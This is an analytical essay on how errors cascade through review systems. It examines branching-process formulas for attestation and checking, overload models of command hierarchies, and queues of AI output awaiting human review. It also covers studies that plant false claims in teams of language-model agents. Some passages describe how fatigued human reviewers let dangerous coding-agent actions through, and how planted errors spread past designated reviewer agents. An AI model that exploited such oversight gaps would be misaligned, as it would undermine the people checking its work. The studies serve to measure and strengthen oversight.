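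This example also exposes a weakness that Orban does not discuss in the formula. He defines *v* as the share of content with attested origin, but multiplying by (1 − *v*) is correct only if *v* is the share of errors that attestation stops. If every document had a valid signature, *v* would be 1 and *R* would be 0, yet the expired partnership would still get through. Suppose instead that attestation exposes 40 per cent of the errors in signed content, and that errors are equally common in signed and unsigned content. Signing half of the content then stops only 20 per cent of errors. With *b* = 10 and *g* = 0, the other checks must stop 87.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in Orban's version.

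Orban plans to measure *v* by counting the content that carries verifiable signatures, which would not reveal the difference. Counting the planted errors that signatures expose would give the quantity required for the formula. The calculations below use *v* in that corrected sense.

### Whether the two checks miss the same errors

Orban justifies the interaction term by arguing that the two checks do not fail independently, because someone who can defeat the attestation system is more likely to be able to defeat verification as well. If so, errors should get past both checks more often than if the checks were independent. But for any *g* above 0, the factor (1 − *gvh*) makes this happen less often. Orban states that the correlation lowers the joint failure rate without showing why, and leaves a derivation to future work.

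The sign can make a large difference to *R*, as a constructed case shows. Let *b* = 10, *v* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.7. If the checks are independent, 15 per cent of errors get past both and *R* is 1.5. Orban's formula with *g* = 1 gives 9.75 per cent and an *R* just below 1. Suppose instead that half of all new errors are glaring and half are subtle. Attestation stops 80 per cent of the glaring errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, while reviewers stop 95 per cent and 45 per cent respectively. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.7, but 22.5 per cent of errors get past both checks and *R* is 2.25. An operator who relied on the formula would think the network was just inside the safe range, when each error was causing more than two others on average.

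The minus sign would be right if the checks had different weaknesses. Suppose half the errors are false sources and half are faulty reasoning. Attestation stops 80 per cent of the false sources and 20 per cent of the faulty reasoning, while reviewers stop 45 per cent of the false sources and 95 per cent of the faulty reasoning. Each check's average catch rate is unchanged, but now only 7.5 per cent of errors get past both, and *R* is 0.75. The value of adding a second check therefore depends on whether it catches what the first one misses, which cannot be worked out from the two average catch rates alone.

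An apparent earlier draft on Orban's project site has a plus sign, (1 + *gvh*), and a different justification. In that draft, attestation and checking reinforce each other because clear records make audits quicker and the prospect of an audit encourages people to keep records. Those effects should lower *R*, but the plus sign raises it. The other version has the reverse problem, with a minus sign where its reasoning would support a plus.

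The next table gives the required *h* under different assumptions, for *b* = 10 and *v* = 0.5. The first and last rows are the mathematical limits for any two checks.

| Relation between the two checks | Required *h* |
|---|---|
| Attestation stops only errors that reviewers would also stop | 0.90 |
| Earlier draft, (1 + *gvh*) with *g* = 1 | 0.86 |
| Independent, *g* = 0 | 0.80 |
| Squared form, *g* = 1 | 0.77 |
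| Orban's main form, (1 − *gvh*) with *g* = 1 | 0.69 |
| Averaging form, *g* = 1 | 0.57 |
| The two checks never stop the same error | 0.40 |

When the overlap is complete, attestation adds nothing, so the requirement stays at 90 per cent. Orban's three forms all contain a minus sign, so they had to fall below 0.80, but he treats this result as confirmation that correlated detection makes the checkers' task easier.

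He reasonably plans to settle doubts about the formula with data, by estimating *g* from a trial, but he restricts *g* to values between 0 and 1. If the checks did share blind spots, the best fit within that range would be 0, and he would conclude that the checks were independent. Allowing negative values would solve the problem.

The researchers would also have to decide which errors to use when measuring *h*. If reviewers see only errors that got past attestation, their measured catch rate already accounts for any overlap between the two checks. Multiplying (1 − *v*) by (1 − *h*) then gives the correct share of errors that get past both checks, and an interaction term would count the overlap twice.

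### Four predictions

Orban draws four hypotheses from the formula and the comparison with metamaterials. The first is that cascade depth, or how far an error travels, follows a power law in unprotected panels, and that mandatory attestation and dual approval at every handoff produce a sharp cut-off. In a branching process, however, a power law appears only at the threshold, so failing to find one in an unprotected panel would not show that the panel was safe.

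Orban also expects protection to make some errors impossible, not just rare. For example, a single automatic date check always catches an outdated credential. The simple model can already express this, because *h* is 1 for that kind of error. He concedes that his trial would be too small to distinguish an impossible error from a very rare one.

The second hypothesis is that errors spread differently within units and between them. Orban argues that AI tools tend to reduce the number of recipients inside a unit and increase the number outside it, while attestation and checking are easier among people who share a context. He applies the formula separately to spread within units and between them, and predicts that the value can be below 1 within units while it is above 1 between them. Errors could then multiply between units even though no unit would see a problem when it checked its own work.

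That warning is useful, but an operator could wrongly conclude from it that a network is safe when both values are below 1. Suppose that each error causes 0.7 new errors in its own unit and 0.6 in other units. If the units are alike, each error causes 1.3 others, and the network is in the failure regime. The test has to use the eigenvalue for the whole network, as in the planner example and as *Effective reproduction number* (2021) does for vaccination in linked populations. Orban is right that a single *R* does not capture the difference between directions, but he offers no rule for combining his two values.

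The hypothesis is also hard to refute. According to Orban's project page, it fails if the two directions do not differ. Two measured values will almost always differ a little, so a fair test would require stating in advance how large the difference should be.

The third hypothesis is that strong attestation and strong checking together can bring *R* below 1 when neither can alone. Orban links this to a positive *g*, but it can happen without any interaction. For example, with *b* = 10, *v* = *h* = 0.7 and *g* = 0, *R* is 3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both.

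Researchers could learn about *g* only under conditions where the two versions of the model give different predictions. At *v* = *h* = 0.7, independent filters keep *R* below 1 only if *b* is less than about 11, but with *g* = 1 the limit is about 22. A test on a network with *b* = 15 could therefore distinguish the two versions. A more general method is to estimate *R* with neither lever, with each alone and with both. If the checks are independent, *R* with both levers times *R* with neither equals the product of the two single-lever values. The first product is larger if the checks share blind spots and smaller if they complement each other.

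Orban's paper answers a different objection. He stresses that the claim is about crossing the threshold, and that the combined reduction in *R* need not exceed the sum of the separate reductions. The earlier draft predicted that it would. That is impossible in the example just given, because each lever alone cuts *R* by 7, from 10 to 3, and no combination can cut an *R* of 10 by more than 14.

The fourth hypothesis is that withdrawing the protections does lasting harm. Orban predicts that recovery would take more than three times as long as the original adoption. He reasons that people lose trust faster than they gain it, that reviewers forget how to check once software does it for them, and that everyone comes to expect the better performance. He describes this as the weakest of the four ideas he borrows from physics, because many systems recover slowly for reasons unrelated to metamaterials.

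### The proposed trial

Orban proposes to test these ideas over 12 weeks in 20 government panels that review applications for research funding. The panels would switch from their existing procedure to a new one at staggered times, a design called a stepped wedge. This lets researchers compare panels with one another and compare each panel before and after its switch.

Researchers would measure the spread by planting tracer errors in fabricated applications at weeks 4, 8 and 12 and following each one through the review. The software would flag these applications so that they could not affect real funding or delay real applicants. Reviewers would know that quality checks were taking place but would learn about the tracers only afterwards. An ethics board would have to approve the plan. Because people may work more carefully when they know they are being watched, the researchers would also record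 two weeks of normal work beforehand.

The main outcome is the 95th percentile of cascade depth. Orban calculates that 20 panels with 75 applications each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same panel. At a correlation of 0.01 he would need 12 panels, and at 0.15 he would need 44.

The researchers would also record the time to a decision, formal appeals, reviewers' hours, agreement between panels, and the share of work done outside the official system. The last measure matters because staff who find the new procedure too slow may create channels that nobody checks. Orban guesses that staff will tolerate about 5 per cent extra work in high-stakes fields and 20 per cent elsewhere. He would not count the new procedure as a success if it reduced cascade depth but slowed decisions or pushed more work outside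 the system. This rule is sensible because a panel can easily pass on fewer errors by making fewer decisions.

### What the trial could and could not settle

The new procedure introduces mandatory fields for the origin of data, automatic eligibility checks, double-blind review, scoring rubrics, scores recorded before discussion, written reasons and random audits all at once. Some of these raise *v* and others raise *h*. Recording scores before discussion probably also lowers *b*, because a reviewer who has committed to a score is less likely to adopt a colleague's mistake. If cascades became shorter, an agency would have good reason to adopt the whole package, but it would not know which parts to keep if it had money for only half of them.

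Orban's paper partly answers this. He writes that a factorial design, which combines high and low levels of attestation with high and low levels of checking, will supply the data to estimate *g*. But the trial he describes has only two conditions, the old procedure and the new one. To estimate *g*, researchers would have to assign panels to all four combinations, which would leave fewer panels for each comparison. The trial cannot test the fourth hypothesis at all, because panels move into the new procedure and never out of it.

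The safeguards also limit how far a tracer can travel. Because the fabricated applications stay separate from the real ones, a false claim cannot become a precedent for another grant or enter a second panel's work. If it passes only through screening, individual review, discussion and a summary memo, its depth cannot be much more than four, whatever *R* would be in the wider institution. Measuring spread between panels, as Orban suggests for the second hypothesis, would require links that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Those links would also complicate the comparison, because an error could pass from a panel using the old procedure to one using the new.

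This makes Orban's assumed variability hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis. He assumes a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.3 for cascade depth. If a short review process limits the depth, 0.3 may be realistic, but then there is no long tail to study. If depths vary as widely as the first hypothesis requires, 0.3 is far too low. In the planner network with inspections spread evenly, the mean depth was 6 and the 95th percentile was 26, which implies a coefficient of at least 0.7. The number of panels needed rises with the square of this coefficient, so the trial would need more than five times as many. The objection would not apply if Orban's figure refers to variation between panels instead of between single cascades, but he does not say so.

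The panel counts need checking. The earlier draft has the same four counts as the later paper, although it used a formula for trials in which every panel stays in one group. Orban notes that the formula for a staggered design makes a smaller correction for similarity within panels, so the counts should have fallen when he switched to it. The description of the design is also inconsistent. It refers to ten treated and ten control panels but also says that all 20 will eventually change procedure.

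On Orban's project page, the main outcome is instead whether a panel's decision process crosses *R* = 1. Cascades can become shorter without such a crossing. In the planner network, moving 200 inspections from all handoffs to the instructions alone cut the 95th percentile of depth from 26 to 15 (42 per cent), even though *R* was below 1 in both cases. A trial could therefore meet the paper's standard for success without meeting the project page's.

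### Simulated data and a more direct test

The trial remains a proposal. The project page lists it as not yet registered, includes a call for institutions to run it, and contains no results from panels. The paper has been accepted for AGI-26, a conference on artificial general intelligence. According to the page, the project's code repository includes a full protocol, a statistical analysis plan and a program that generates synthetic data.

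Synthetic data can show whether the planned analysis works, for example by revealing that 20 panels are too few. But data generated from Orban's formula cannot test that formula, because the analysis would only recover the sign that the programmer put in. A more informative simulation would follow several kinds of error through a panel and give each check its own catch rate for each kind. The modeller could then make the checks miss the same kinds of error in some runs and different kinds in others, and see whether the analysis can distinguish the two cases.

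In a real panel, researchers could estimate *R* without the interaction term by planting tracers, counting the share that gets past both checks and multiplying that share by *b*. With *v* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.7, the share would be 15 per cent if the checks were independent and about 10 per cent under Orban's formula with *g* = 1. Even if researchers knew *v* and *h* exactly, they would need roughly 330 independent tracers for an 80 per cent chance of telling the two shares apart. Results from the same panel tend to be similar, so at Orban's assumed correlation of 0.05, each of the 20 panels would have to process more than 80 tracers, but his power calculation allows for only 75 applications per panel.

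## A headquarters and its field units: errors that create more work

In Orban's formula, a panel with a thousand applications stops the same share of errors as a panel with ten. In an older model, workload is the main cause of error. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, bring together work from 2001 and 2002 on how organisations break down when wrong decisions create more decisions to make. They wanted to know how to protect an organisation from such a breakdown and how to cause one in an enemy's organisation.

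In one scenario, a company suffers a large loss and restructures a weak division. The staff spend much of their time explaining themselves to new managers, so they give less attention to daily decisions and make more mistakes. Performance falls further, and the company steps up the restructuring.

### The two equations

The model has two members, a headquarters and a field unit that carries out its commands. The headquarters answers every order from above and every request from the field with one command. Correct commands succeed. Wrong ones cause problems in the field, which come back as new requests:

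*x*(*t* + 1) = *u*(*t*) + *y*(*t*)

*y*(*t* + 1) = *K* · *x*(*t*) · *f*(*x*(*t*))

Here *t* counts time steps, *u* is the number of orders from above in a step, *y* is the number of requests from the field, and *x* is the number of commands that the headquarters issues, which is also its workload. *K* is the number of new requests that one wrong command causes. It is higher when the field is easily confused or an adversary is quick to exploit mistakes. The share of commands that are wrong, *f*, follows an S-curve:

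*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*x* − *a*)/*w*))

The capacity *a* is the load at which half of the commands are wrong, and the width *w* sets how gradually accuracy falls around that point. (Hubbard and colleagues call the width *b*, which here already means the number of recipients per output.)

The S-curve comes from laboratory experiments in which people became less accurate as they had to decide faster. Hubbard and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for complex team decisions is scarce, and they only conjecture that the same shape applies. Research on patent examiners supports at least the direction of the effect. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

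### Why the collapse is abrupt

The load stays steady only if *x* = *u* + *K* · *x* · *f*(*x*), or equivalently *u* = *x*(1 − *K* · *f*(*x*)). The table shows this balance for a constructed example with a capacity of 10, a width of 1 and *K* = 2.

| Load on the headquarters, *x* | Share of commands that are wrong | Orders per step that keep the load steady, *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.93 |
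| 6 | 1.8% | 5.78 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 6.34 |
| 7.3 | 6.3% | 6.38 |
| 8 | 12% | 6.09 |
| 9 | 27% | 4.16 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |

The last column peaks at about 6.4 orders a step, and no balance exists above that. At the peak, the headquarters still gets about 94 per cent of its commands right, so a manager who watched only the error rate might see little reason to worry.

Suppose orders rise to 6.5 a step, with no requests waiting at the start. A wrong command comes back as extra load two steps later. Over the first eight of these two-step cycles, the load rises slowly from 6.5 to 8.0, and the share of wrong commands goes from 3 to 12 per cent. Three cycles later, the load is 13 and 95 per cent of commands are wrong. From then on, the load more than doubles every cycle.

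The reason is that each extra request can cause errors in two ways: the headquarters may answer it wrongly, and it takes time away from everything else. At the peak, one wrong command causes two requests, of which the headquarters gets about 6.4 per cent wrong, making 0.13 new errors. The branching-process formula, with *K* in place of *b* and *f* in place of 1 − *h*, would therefore give an *R* of only 0.13. But the extra load also causes an average of 0.87 errors in the headquarters' other commands, which brings the total to 1. Tracer errors would not reveal this second effect, because those other commands are unrelated to the planted claim.

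A temporary surge can also cause a collapse. At six orders a step, the load settles at 6.3, with 2.4 per cent of commands wrong. If a surge pushes the load past a second, unstable balance at 8.1, errors keep growing after the surge ends. Above a load of 10, even stopping all new orders does not help, because more than half of the commands are wrong and each wrong one brings back two requests.

Halving *K* to 1 raises the limit by 10 per cent, from 6.38 to about 7.05 orders a step. The gain is small because few commands are wrong below the limit, so there are few requests to prevent. Raising the capacity by 20 per cent, to 12, raises the limit by 28 per cent, to about 8.15. Part of that gain comes from keeping the width at 1. If the width also grew by 20 per cent, the limit would rise by exactly 20 per cent, to 7.66.

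Hubbard and colleagues note that the system is stable in theory when *K* is below 1, but the share of wrong commands can still rise rapidly. With *K* = 0.5, for example, the low-error balance disappears at about 7.8 orders a step. The load then climbs from 9 to about 15.5 and stays there, with almost every command wrong. The system recovers only if orders are cut below 6.7 a step, well under the level that caused the collapse.

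Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, reached a similar result with a separate model of organisations that face a stream of routine interruptions. Once too many have piled up, an organisation that had been absorbing them starts to amplify them, even if no single interruption is unusual or serious.

### How overload travels through a hierarchy

Hubbard and colleagues extend the model to a hierarchy with one unit at the top, a middle layer and four field units. The load on a middle unit is the sum of commands from above and requests from below, and the S-curve gives the share of errors the unit adds at that load. If 5 per cent of incoming commands are already wrong and the unit introduces errors into 10 per cent of the rest, 14.5 per cent of the commands it passes on are wrong. It also asks its superior for clarification, in proportion to both the incoming errors and its own,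 and to *K*.

When one field unit struggles, it sends more questions to its superior. The superior gets busier and makes more mistakes in its commands to every subordinate, including those that were coping well, and they then send more questions too. A map that showed only how the first false claim spread would omit the units that had been coping well.

In the simulations, the error rate in commands to the field stayed almost constant as orders from the top increased, then rose abruptly. The researchers also sent different numbers of extra requests to the two outermost field units to see how much uneven load the hierarchy could handle.

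They then replaced the middle layer with a broker that redistributes tasks, sending fewer to units that return many requests. The broker has its own S-curve, and traffic in both directions counts towards its load. The network still collapsed abruptly, but at a higher rate of orders. It also tolerated more field requests and larger differences between units.

A broker can use spare capacity but cannot create it. Suppose two units each have the example's limit of 6.38. If one receives seven orders a step and the other five, the first collapses, but both are safe with six each. If 13 orders arrive each step, no way of dividing them keeps both units safe.

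The size of the broker's advantage is less certain because the published equations for the two networks differ in other ways. The broker sends commands to each of four equally busy field units at half the rate it receives them, while a middle unit passes them on at the full rate. If each of the middle unit's subordinates receives commands at that full rate, the field units in the original hierarchy had twice as much work. The equation for the broker's questions to its superior also omits *K*. A fair test of redistribution would use the same *K* and the same volume of work in both networks.

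### Searching for a better division of decisions

A broker redistributes tasks, but an organisation can also change who makes each decision and who hears about it. Hubbard and colleagues model this with a team of three, a foreman, a scout and a robot, fighting a fire at a chemical plant. The team has to decide when to call an escape vehicle for the foreman, when and where to drop the extinguishing material, which flight path to take, and how the scout should leave. Some decisions depend on others. For instance, the team must know the target before it can choose a flight path. If the necessary information is missing, the model gives the decision zero accuracy.

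Members share a decision either by announcing it at once or by waiting until someone asks. Both methods take up attention, and accuracy falls as time pressure rises. The researchers manually wrote a six-hour forecast of each decision's difficulty and urgency. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far, then searched for the arrangement with the highest average accuracy.

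The search found arrangements that scored much better and looked sensible, and the best one changed with the forecast. A program can therefore find good arrangements by the model's measure, but the score does not include the fire, so the result does not show whether a real team would put it out sooner. Each forecast also stayed fixed, although better decisions would change what happened next.

A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best arrangement, and the researchers describe their results as only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. They could have checked how good the results were by having a computer try every arrangement of the required links. There are 81 ways to divide four decisions among three members, and the model lists seven dependencies between decisions, each with two ways of sharing, so there are at most 10,368 arrangements.

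### Levers that use up attention

Of the interventions in the two-member example, ignoring low-priority requests requires the smallest change. At 6.5 orders a step, the headquarters can hold its load at 7.3 by ignoring fewer than 2 per cent of incoming items. This assumes that ignoring them does no harm and that nobody asks again. If each ignored item led to two new requests, as a wrong command does, ignoring it would increase the load.

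Hubbard and colleagues recommend delegating through orders that state a goal and leave the method to the subordinate. In their model this lowers *K*, because the field can solve more problems without asking. The gain would be larger if delegation also removed some decisions from headquarters entirely. But the two-member model leaves out the main drawback of delegation, because the field always carries out correct commands successfully and never makes bad decisions of its own.

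The same omission affects their preference for action by veto over action by permission. Under permission, a subordinate waits for approval before acting, so an overloaded superior who ignores the request blocks the action. Under veto, the subordinate goes ahead unless the superior objects. Ignored messages then don't stop the organisation from acting, which is an advantage when delay is dangerous, but they leave actions unchecked. Veto is therefore better where subordinates are reliable or their mistakes are easy to undo. For a rare and irreversible action, it may be better to accept the delay.

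Checks also take up attention, so a check that helps in a model without capacity limits can do harm when capacity is limited. Suppose the headquarters rereads every command and catches half of the wrong ones, and correcting them takes no extra time. This halves the number of requests per wrong command, and in a simple branching process it would halve *R*. But if each rereading takes 20 per cent as long as a decision, the limit becomes 7.05/1.2, or about 5.9 orders a step. The new check would cause an organisation that was coping with six orders a step to collapse. The check raises the limit only if it takes less than about 10 per cent as long as a decision, or about 4 per cent if the headquarters has to make each rejected decision again.

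A halt can have the same effect if work continues to arrive. If six orders arrive each step, pausing the headquarters for one step leaves it with a load of 12.6 when it restarts, above the tipping point of 8.1. It would have to spread the backlog over 17 steps to keep its total input below the limit. Anyone planning a halt therefore needs to stop the incoming work as well, or decide in advance what to discard.

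Alarms can also add to the load. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and others of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. It found that too many alerts could obscure the signs crews needed for a diagnosis, and that false alerts from automated safeguards could lead crews to take the wrong action. Hubbard and colleagues advise supervising weak units more closely, but this also adds to the load because it takes up a superior's time. Their alternative is to let a weak unit fail if its task is not critical.

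Naito calculates that doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years if the work of reviewing submissions grows by 30 per cent a year. He proposes capping the amount of work that institutions admit for review, which makes some people wait. He has not calibrated his model.

Hubbard and colleagues offer their levers as suggestions to test in more detailed models or experiments. They call their models "intellective", meaning small and abstract, and use them to look for tendencies, not to predict what a particular organisation will do. The limit of 6.38 similarly shows that a limit can exist and which changes would move it, but the *K* of 2 was not measured in a real headquarters.

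### Queues of AI output waiting for human review

Later researchers have applied similar reasoning to people who check the work of AI systems. The closest model, in Bartolucci and Vivo's *Queue & AI* (2026), treats a human team as a queue in which missed errors return as repair work. In one of its examples, a task takes an hour by hand, while reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour. Errors get past review in 15 per cent of drafts, and repairing each of those drafts takes about 2.3 hours on average. The AI route therefore takes an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.3, or about 0.85 hours. If repairs averaged more than about 3.3 hours, the AI route would take longer than manual work.

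With these figures, AI can stop an overloaded team's queue from growing, but only if the team uses it enough. If tasks arrive 5 per cent faster than people can handle them by hand, at least 32 per cent must go through AI. For a team with time to spare, AI can lengthen the wait even though it saves time on average, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. In the example, this happens whenever manual work would fill less than 76 per cent of the team's time.

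Reviewers in this model check less when they are busy, even if they never tire, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one comparison, as risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, the probability of error at which a draft was worth checking rose from 11 to 33 per cent. When the equations have several solutions, Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one, so their results do not show whether a surge could push the queue into a worse state.

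Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a tiring reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. With each further review, the chance of missing a dangerous action rises by 2 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. A software filter selects which of 125 actions the reviewer sees. When the filter sent the reviewer 64 per cent of them, 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when it sent them all. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows how extra checking can backfire but not how often it does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) applies the same idea, with software that takes a person's accumulated workload into account before handing over another case.

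The amount of review needed also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Field studies of software development support parts of the mechanism. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that aimed to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company eventually reached its target, but the load per reviewer also doubled. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational company what had changed since AI began writing code. Forty-seven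 per cent said their reviews now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, and 19 per cent said less often. Those who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of their reviews. These changes are consistent with overload, but the code may also have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

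None of these field studies measures the whole loop from overload to missed errors and back to more work. A software company could measure it from its own records. For each reviewer and week, it would need the number of changes waiting, the share of approved changes that later needed repair, and the number of new reviews that each repair required. The first two would give the S-curve, and the third *K*. Because busy weeks may also bring harder changes, the company would get a more reliable curve by assigning some of the load at random.

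## Teams of language-model agents: following one planted error

Researchers can trace which error caused which more easily in teams of language-model agents than in a company's records, because they can plant an error, log every message and run the same task many times. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in teams built with six software frameworks. They fitted a model to how the errors spread and tested an intervention, a layer of software that checks claims before agents pass them on.

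### Deciding that an agent has adopted a claim

An agent may repeat a false claim only to reject it, or rely on one without stating it. Xie and colleagues therefore count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on it. For example, the false claim might be that a project needs version 2 of a software library. An agent that points out the mistake has not adopted the claim, but one that lists version 2 among the requirements has, as has one that writes code for version 2 without mentioning the requirement.

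To fit their model, the researchers first ran a simpler test in which they gave one agent a random codeword and counted every agent whose output contained that exact string. This makes counting easy, but copying a meaningless string is different from relying on a false claim, so the fitted values may not apply to real errors.

### A model of repeated exposure

In the simplest branching process, each error has one chance to spread. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent that holds a claim can pass it on in every round until the agent recovers, for example by correcting itself or losing track of the claim.

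Let *h* be the probability that an agent rejects a false claim from one neighbour, so the agent accepts it with probability 1 − *h* (the paper's β). If 1 − *h* is 0.3 and two neighbours hold the claim, the agent rejects both messages with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and adopts the claim with probability 0.51. A third neighbour raises this to about 0.66. Each extra neighbour adds less than the one before, so this model also leaves out any need for several neighbours to reinforce a claim before an agent adopts it.

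The model follows the probability *s* that each agent holds the claim. The chance *q* that an agent adopts it from its neighbours in a given round is

*q* = 1 − (1 − (1 − *h*)*s*₁)(1 − (1 − *h*)*s*₂)…,

with one bracket for each neighbour. The recovery rate *δ* is the share of adopters that drop the claim in a round. The agent's own probability then becomes

*s*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*(*t*) + (1 − *s*(*t*))*q*(*t*).

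In the example, the agent's probability of holding the claim after one round is 0.51. If *δ* is 0.1 and both neighbours still hold the claim, this probability rises to 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.71, after the next round. Coverage is the average of *s* over all agents, which is the expected share of the team that holds the claim.

While few agents hold the claim, an agent rarely hears it from two neighbours at once, so the number of adopters grows by a factor of about 1 − *δ* + *b*(1 − *h*) each round. *b* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who reads whom, used instead of the average number of recipients. It is 4 for five agents who all read one another, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four outer agents.

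The claim spreads at first if *b*(1 − *h*) is greater than *δ*. Dividing one by the other gives

*R* = *b*(1 − *h*)/*δ*,

because an adopter convinces about *b*(1 − *h*) others a round and stays an adopter for 1/*δ* rounds on average. If every agent dropped the claim after one round, *δ* would be 1 and the formula would reduce to *b*(1 − *h*).

### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues ran the codeword test on teams of five agents, with 20 runs of five rounds for each topology. They then chose the values of 1 − *h* and *δ* that best reproduced the average coverage. The mean squared error was generally on the order of 0.001, so the model typically missed by about three percentage points. This is a weak test of the model because they fitted two parameters to four data points per topology, and many curves that rise and level off would have fitted about as well.

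The researchers also fitted the model to logs from the six frameworks, in which the planted claim was part of a real task. The mean squared error was 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

The fitted recovery rates in these logs lie between 0 and 0.02, which is too low for the ratio *R* to be useful. For the framework AutoGen, *R* is about 545 in a team of four agents. For two other frameworks, *δ* is zero to three decimal places, so *R* cannot be calculated. Xie and colleagues recommend checking the difference *b*(1 − *h*) − *δ* in such cases and describe *R* as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The difference indicates whether the claim spreads at first. But when recovery is zero and every agent can reach every other, the claim in the model eventually reaches every agent unless the checks are perfect.

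### One tracer error in six frameworks

For their main measurement of spread, the researchers planted a tracer error in the first agent's standing instructions. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer.

In five of the six frameworks, all the agents adopted the error in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 per cent did. In the chain-based frameworks, LangChain and MetaGPT, the error spread one agent at a time. In the hub-based frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, the share of agents with the error jumped once the hub had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, whose agents share one conversation, nearly all the agents had it within three steps.

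These results show that giving one agent the job of reviewer does not reliably stop an error. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary errors spread, because the errors were planted in standing instructions, which agents are built to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the team's final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs for 17 of the 18 combinations of framework and task type. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 47 per cent. Claims that the researchers had worded to sound credible reached the final result far more often.

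The teams were also too small to show whether a cascade would keep growing in a larger network, because an error in a team of four can cause at most three others.

### Why the criterion fails for a chain

In LangChain and MetaGPT, agents read only the work of agents before them. The largest eigenvalue of any network without loops is zero, so by the model's criterion an error should not spread in either, but it reached 89 per cent of the agents in LangChain and 100 per cent in MetaGPT. The codeword test has the same problem because its layered topology is a one-way chain. A variant gives each pair of neighbours a 30 per cent chance of a backward link, but with four pairs there was a 24 per cent chance of adding none.

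The eigenvalue describes growth over many generations, which requires a route back to earlier agents. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) states that the network must be irreducible, meaning that every agent can reach every other by some route, a condition that Xie and colleagues omit. An error in a one-way chain cannot grow forever, but it can still reach the last agent.

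The simple branching formula is more informative here. The fit to LangChain's logs gives 1 − *h* = 0.985, and each agent has one immediate successor, so *R* is also 0.985. Although this is below the threshold, the average cascade in an unlimited chain would contain 67 errors, far more than the four agents in this chain. For a short chain, an operator should directly calculate the chance that an error reaches the last agent. With three handoffs, that chance is 0.985³, or about 96 per cent.

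The fitted curve for a chain can rise despite the zero eigenvalue, partly because the researchers gave every agent the same initial probability, equal to the observed coverage after the first round. This discards the position of the planted error, which matters most in a chain.

Niu and colleagues measured the effect of topology under much tighter control. Six copies of the model grok-4.3 answered invented questions with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and a planted false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. On average, 0.667 agents believed the false report when its sender had two neighbours, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five. These averages equal *b*(1 − *h*), where *b* is the number of neighbours and 1 − *h* is one third.

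In all 420 decisions, the agents trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and two of the six private sources were below 0.80. The match therefore shows only that the model followed this rule. Niu and colleagues do not present the experiment as an estimate of how easily real errors spread.

In more informative follow-up runs on 12 of the tasks, they let the cascade continue. With four or five neighbours, the error reached only a third of the other agents on average, although *R* had started above 1. The agents with better sources rejected the report no matter how often it might reach them. The branching process would have overestimated the later spread because it assumes that each handoff gives the error a new, independent chance to spread.

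### Errors from the hub and from outer agents

Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in the hub spread to all the agents in both hub-based frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted the error in an outer agent instead, the infection rate was 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph.

The rates for outer agents are surprisingly low, because in a team of four the agent that receives the planted error is already a quarter of the team. A rate below 25 per cent means that either this agent often did not adopt the error or the researchers did not count it. In LangGraph, the hub also decides which worker acts next, and a worker that it never calls cannot pass anything on. The comparison may therefore reflect how often outer agents used the error as well as how far it travelled.

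Even so, the model underestimates the gap. It treats a message as equally likely to be accepted in either direction, so early growth from the hub of a four-agent team should be only √3, or about 1.7, times as large as from an outer agent. The measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3, probably partly because workers follow a manager's instructions more readily than a manager accepts their reports. A better model would use a separate *h* for each direction, as the table of who causes what does for planners and workers.

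### Late corrections and early mistakes

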